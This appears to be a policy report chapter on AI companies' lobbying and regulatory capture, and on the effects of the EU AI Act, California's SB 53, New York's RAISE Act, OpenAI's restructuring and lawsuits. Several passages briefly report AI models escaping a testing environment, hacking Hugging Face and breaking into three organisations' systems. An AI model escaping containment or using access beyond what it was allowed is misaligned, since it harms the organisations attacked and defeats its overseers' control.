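Researchers held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, when nobody was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy. A company sets the agenda when, for example, it gets officials to discuss a race with China instead of surveillance, or offers its own voluntary policy as the starting point for a law. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and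 control of information in nine.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise says that technology firms have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may press a regulator to protect them from AI. Large companies' support for some regulation is therefore not enough evidence for Carney's charge that they write the rules for their own benefit.

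Lobbying has grown a great deal since those interviews. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, published what individual companies spent on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, on AI and everything else:

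| Company | Spending |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Fortune (2026) calculated that these six companies had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta's spending stayed at $5.9 million in the third quarter, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that the industry's spending jumped as regulation became more likely. These sums are small for such companies. At the second-quarter rate, Meta would spend about $24 million a year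 on lobbying, or 0.02 percent of its capital spending, so it could afford far more.

The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50 percent more than four years earlier, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* estimates that the industry has 890 full-time lobbyists there, up from 699 in 2023. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives the latest spending figure, €73 million, which is lower only because it covers just the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Their spending has risen by 57.8 percent since 2020. LobbyControl campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, but it uses the companies' own declarations and suspects that some are too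 low.

Companies also get more of officials' time than civil society organisations do. The European Commission held five workshops while drafting the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to loosen EU digital rules, including those on AI. The 138 participants included 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. LobbyControl points out that the package closely matches what the industry had asked for. This may be a sign of regulatory capture but does not prove it, because the Commission had already made competitiveness a priority and may have wanted many of the same changes. Technology companies also sometimes lobby against one another, so their spending does not all support the same policies.

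In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One expert in the interview study said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million. The threat of such spending may be enough to affect a politician's behaviour, even if the fund spends nothing in that politician's district.

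Companies influence research more subtly. Academics who study large models often need a company's computing power, which draws them towards questions that interest the company. Companies don't have to change anyone's mind to have influence. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can simply support people who already agree with them.

People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister known for criticising technology companies, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from part of the EU's AI Act. The experts disagreed about how common such cases were, but several expected more of them once there were rules to interpret.

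Officials' lack of technical knowledge may matter more than any of this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people who know more, and that the dominant companies supplying the answers have their own interests. According to Stanford HAI, 37 percent of the witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress in 2025 came from industry and 15 percent from academia. The former staffer said that debating technical details with a company is like arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side produces the numbers.

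Companies do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies, at least in public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract every citation and checked samples by hand. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

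But a regulator may give more weight to a company's unsupported statement about its own model than to a charity's comment with 40 footnotes. The study also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its data. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields, so companies that supply less evidence don't necessarily have less influence.

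Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of 27 capture tactics in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits. One of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Their list helps people recognise these tactics, but it can't show how often they succeed.

### What companies need from governments

The lobbying budgets are also evidence against the sceptics, because companies would not spend so much on governments that had no power over them. AI data centres need land, grid connections and permits, and in 2025 their total power capacity was 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand. Microsoft told the European Commission in an email that faster permits were a "strategic priority". Legislators and courts decide whether a developer needs a licence for the text it trains on. Governments are also large customers. The US government's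 order of June 2026 shut down two of the world's most capable models within hours, despite their owner's objections.

As Shamir argued, the chip supply chain gives a few American allies power over the industry. Taiwan is the clearest case, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Most countries have no such leverage. If Paraguay refuses a data centre, the company can build in Brazil. Even a government with a large market may face pressure from another government as well as from a company. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would seek President Trump's help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A government's power over AI companies depends on what it controls and which companies or governments it is willing to antagonise. Smaller countries will usually need to act together.

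Large companies' advantages over public bodies could also grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will become richer and more powerful and will lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own models to persuade the public. It cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. One case doesn't establish a trend, but a government that plans to use its power over permits or contracts has some reason to act soon.

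Cheaper training helps public bodies, but it does not close the gap with the leading companies. Olmo 3.1, a fully open American model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, cost about $2.75 million to train and matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. But if the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $300 million today would still cost about $33 million in two years, and by then the companies would have used the same savings to build something better.

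### Hiring the experts

Britain has shown that a government can acquire its own technical knowledge. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million of public money, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests leading models, sometimes before their release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

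Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the institute advertised salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below Meta's offers. It could still recruit because some researchers care about the work, and because few other employers outside the AI companies can examine unreleased models.

The institute's work answers the claim that only builders can understand AI, but it does not give the institute power over those builders. The government set up the institute without a legal right to demand a model or stop a release, so its early access depended on the companies' agreement. An institute in that position has to consider whether a company will withhold its next model after harsh public criticism. Its staff can also leave for the companies whose models they have been testing, and their training makes them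 more attractive to hire.

### Building, limiting and persuading

A public body can influence AI by building an alternative, by setting limits on what companies do, or by changing what companies choose to build. The sceptics' figures weaken the case for building more than the case for the other two. The cost of competing at the frontier depends on how much the leading companies spend, and South Korea's vice-minister for science has called competition with American companies on equal terms unrealistic. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But companies also make most of the best open models, and can stop releasing them. The public model behind Ticino's translator gives the canton a choice of tools, but little influence over what OpenAI does.

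To set limits, a government needs legal authority, people who can tell whether a company is complying, and the will to act when one isn't. It does not need to match anyone's spending on chips. The sceptics' case here rests on regulatory capture, for which the evidence is mixed. Lack of expertise is a more certain problem. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, and said that technology companies had broken such long-standing rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening. Wei and colleagues recommend measures that cost far less than a frontier model, including more technical staff in government and civil society, research funding from outside the industry, and better access to policymakers for civil society.

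Influencing what companies build can be even cheaper. A good public test in Yoruba or Thai gives every developer a target and shows customers which ones miss it. Developers still make the final decision, as OpenAI did with Iceland's volunteers, so this works best when the change costs them little or helps them sell. OpenAI had no reason to refuse better Icelandic, but it would have much more reason to refuse a chatbot that, like Alpha Chat, doesn't try to prolong conversations. A ministry that wants such a chatbot will probably need a law or a very large contract.

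## What laws, purchasing, lawsuits and campaigns have changed

Governments, charities, authors and voters have all tried to change what AI companies do. Judging whether they succeeded requires comparing what a company did with what it would probably have done anyway. For example, OpenAI published a policy on dangerous models in 2023, before any law required one, so little credit for it should go to a later law that requires such policies.

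### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including large language models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

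The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Switzerland's Apertus used about two-thirds of that amount and South Korea's A.X K1 about a fifth. The heavier duties therefore fall mainly on large foreign companies, and most national teams have only the basic ones.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice or show that they comply in some other way. Independent experts drafted the code from September 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complain in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few American companies also got separate meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz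 is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for a think tank that wanted a strict code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

The third draft of the code moved several risks, including those to fundamental rights and from child sexual abuse material, into an appendix of voluntary measures. Civil society participants protested in a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). When the final code came out in July 2025, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it contained important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that the companies had "obtained important concessions". The campaigners seem to have recovered part of what the third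 draft took out, with help from members of parliament.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on security. Signing seems to have made little difference to what companies disclose. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models. The 18 from signatories averaged 27.6, and the other 21 averaged 26.3. The signatories' models scored lower on training data (45.1 percent against 51.2) and on computing and energy (5.6 percent against 16.7). The other companies probably did better there because they released more open-weight models, which require some documentation. All these scores date from before the Commission could impose penalties.

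Just before enforcement began, the EU weakened another part of the Act. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, including in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The amendment also added some new prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). It left the duties for general-purpose models in place, but the delayed rules may matter more to people whom hiring software unfairly rejects in 2026.

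### What enforcement has achieved so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine AI companies, restrict the sale of their models in the EU, and demand that they let it evaluate those models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Refusing to supply information is an offence in itself.

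These powers may have influenced Anthropic before they took effect. The Commission spent months in 2026 seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI had offered the EU access to one of its own models, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman then said the AI Office would be able to insist on access from August (IAPP). Anthropic had agreed to share the model by June. The prospect of an order in August gave it a good reason to agree, though it was already giving access to more organisations and might have included the EU eventually.

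In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, and that the office found the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests for information.

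On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers think the law does not cover the two incidents because both happened during testing. The Commission could answer that a provider has to assess the risks of its advanced models, and that an escape during testing shows it did this badly. If the companies won, Europe would have rules for models on the market but very little control over dangerous work in a laboratory.

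The Commission also has to consider how the American government will react. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

### State laws in California and New York

California's law began as a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have made AI companies hire outside auditors to check that they followed their own safety procedures. A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on what the state should do instead. The draft drew more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The report's approach became the basis of SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 had by then lost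 several provisions on safety and liability after industry lobbying.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The bill sets no particular standard for the framework, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, so a company has to describe its practices, however limited they are.

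Twelve developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily after a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the law mainly added a legal duty to follow them. But companies can revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the significant changes. A language model did most of the coding and one researcher checked it, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall trend toward weaker commitments.

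SB 53 requires a company that revises its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. Anthropic has adopted almost the same wording in one of its own documents, a small but visible effect of the law. Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong thing to require, because a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it changed.

The law also has no routine inspections. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public accusation fits this prediction. In February 2026 an outside watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it (Fortune).

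When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned about it because OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, which the vetoed bill would have required but SB 53 does not (Mission Local).

The hack changed the politics more than the law had. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

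New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened. The legislature passed it in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back some of what Hochul had removed. The final version, signed in March 2026, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue, while Europe's maximum is at least 15 times that share.

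New York kept a provision, absent from California's law, that lets a new office in its financial regulator write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), so the state can respond to a new danger without passing another law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Supporters see these laws as a way to collect evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims, and that the results can inform stronger laws later. They note that New York and Illinois have already copied the approach. But California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and will not name the models involved (Johnson, 2025). The summary will help officials learn how common such incidents are, but it will be little use to a hospital choosing between two suppliers.

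### Three proposals in Congress

The United States still has no federal law on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would let states keep stricter laws.

The proposals differ in how much a company could do before the regulator stepped in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how quickly models become more capable. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody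 intended, as happened to Hugging Face.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would change the technology most, but it is also the furthest from taking effect. President Trump would have to sign it, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. New York's experience suggests that a bill can be weakened considerably between its first and final versions.

### Purchasing

A government can also try to influence companies through what it buys. The European Technological Sovereignty Package, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, includes sovereignty requirements for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Critics object that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement. Their share of spending could be higher or lower, since a single defence contract may be worth more than hundreds of small ones. American cloud companies could compete for most contracts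 much as they do now. Member states and the Parliament can still change the package.

A strong requirement might persuade an American company to hand control of its European data centres to a separate European firm, but it would probably not change the models that run there. Smaller purchases, such as Ticino's translator, are also unlikely to change the models.

The American government's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed that even a very large customer may not get its way quickly. The government wanted fewer restrictions, so greater purchasing power does not necessarily make AI safer.

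### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a for-profit company that it controlled. In December 2024 it announced that this company would become a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public mission. Under the plan, the charity would receive shares in the company but lose control of it.

More than 50 Californian charities and foundations asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets of OpenAI's charity. A separate group of academics and former OpenAI employees asked Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, to keep the charity in control of the company. Both officials had legal authority over the charity and could have gone to court to block the restructuring. OpenAI was also short of time, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could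 cut its investment by billions of dollars if the company did not restructure by the end of 2025.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the charity's control, saying it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The settlement of October 2025 let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. When the directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits.

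OpenAI would almost certainly not have accepted all this without outside pressure, since five months before changing course it had announced the opposite. The coalition was only partly responsible, because Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring. The coalition also failed to get much of what it wanted. The Foundation received only about 26 percent of the shares, the old limits on investors' profits disappeared, and most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves to stop a release. The settlement therefore gives the Foundation a power that might one day change a model, but only if a few people are willing to use it.

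### Copyright and the suit to stop development

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

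Anthropic would not have paid without the lawsuit. But it had begun buying and scanning printed books months before the authors sued, so it was already moving away from piracy. The settlement did not require it to retrain or withdraw any model. Anthropic can also afford the $1.5 billion settlement, since its contract with xAI for computing power costs about that much every five weeks.

In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to reveal what is in their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government reports in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

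On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and cites the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

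Those warnings make it hard for the defendants to call the danger imaginary, but they are far from enough to secure an order that halts an industry. The judge would have to decide that a law about business practices covers a question that Congress has repeatedly declined to settle, and the companies would appeal. The suit could matter even if it fails, because plaintiffs in American courts can often obtain internal documents. Florida's attorney general might also obtain such documents, having sued OpenAI earlier in 2026 for allegedly hiding the risks of ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

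### Data centres and the midterm elections

Voters have had the most direct success. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota.

These votes had some effect, since the companies clearly would have preferred to build, but it is hard to say how much. The measures restrict construction in different ways, and a developer that one county turns away can try the next. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a company could meet those objections by paying for its own power supply, without changing its models. But if enough places refuse, computing power will become more expensive and companies will have to train fewer or smaller models than they planned.

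On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and those in favour of AI safety did well, but this is weak evidence that voters cared about AI, because groups that backed Democrats would have done well that year whatever their cause. Politicians may still conclude that voters cared. A candidate who saw the industry spend heavily and lose has less reason to fear it next time, which could affect the three bills in Congress.

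### When pressure works, and for whom

Outsiders gained the most when a company needed someone's permission by a certain date. OpenAI could not safely restructure without the agreement of two attorneys general, and a data centre cannot open without local approval. Delay hurt these companies more than it hurt the people withholding permission. Writers sued Anthropic after it had finished training, when a court could make the company pay for their books but the model had already learned from them.

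Pressure on legislation also works best early, but it has to continue. Companies that failed to stop the AI Act had further chances when the experts drafted the code and when the EU amended the Act. In New York, the governor rewrote a bill the legislature had already passed. A company with full-time lobbyists can attend every stage, while a charity with two people working on AI may have moved on by the third draft. Funding those two salaries might achieve more than a one-off campaign.

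Most of these efforts changed the terms on which companies build and sell AI, such as who controls the company, what it must publish, whom it must pay and where it can build. There is little sign that they changed how the models behave. The clearest exception in 2026 was the stricter filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 to end the American export controls. The American government, which obtained this change, had the power to shut the model down. The European Commission now has a similar power within the EU market but has not yet used it.

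Small countries can share in that power if they belong to the EU. Estonia could not make OpenAI hand over a model for testing, but the AI Office can do so on behalf of all 27 members. A small country outside such a bloc has to find something a company needs from it in particular. Delaware has fewer people than Estonia, yet its attorney general was able to help keep a charity in control of OpenAI because the company had incorporated there.
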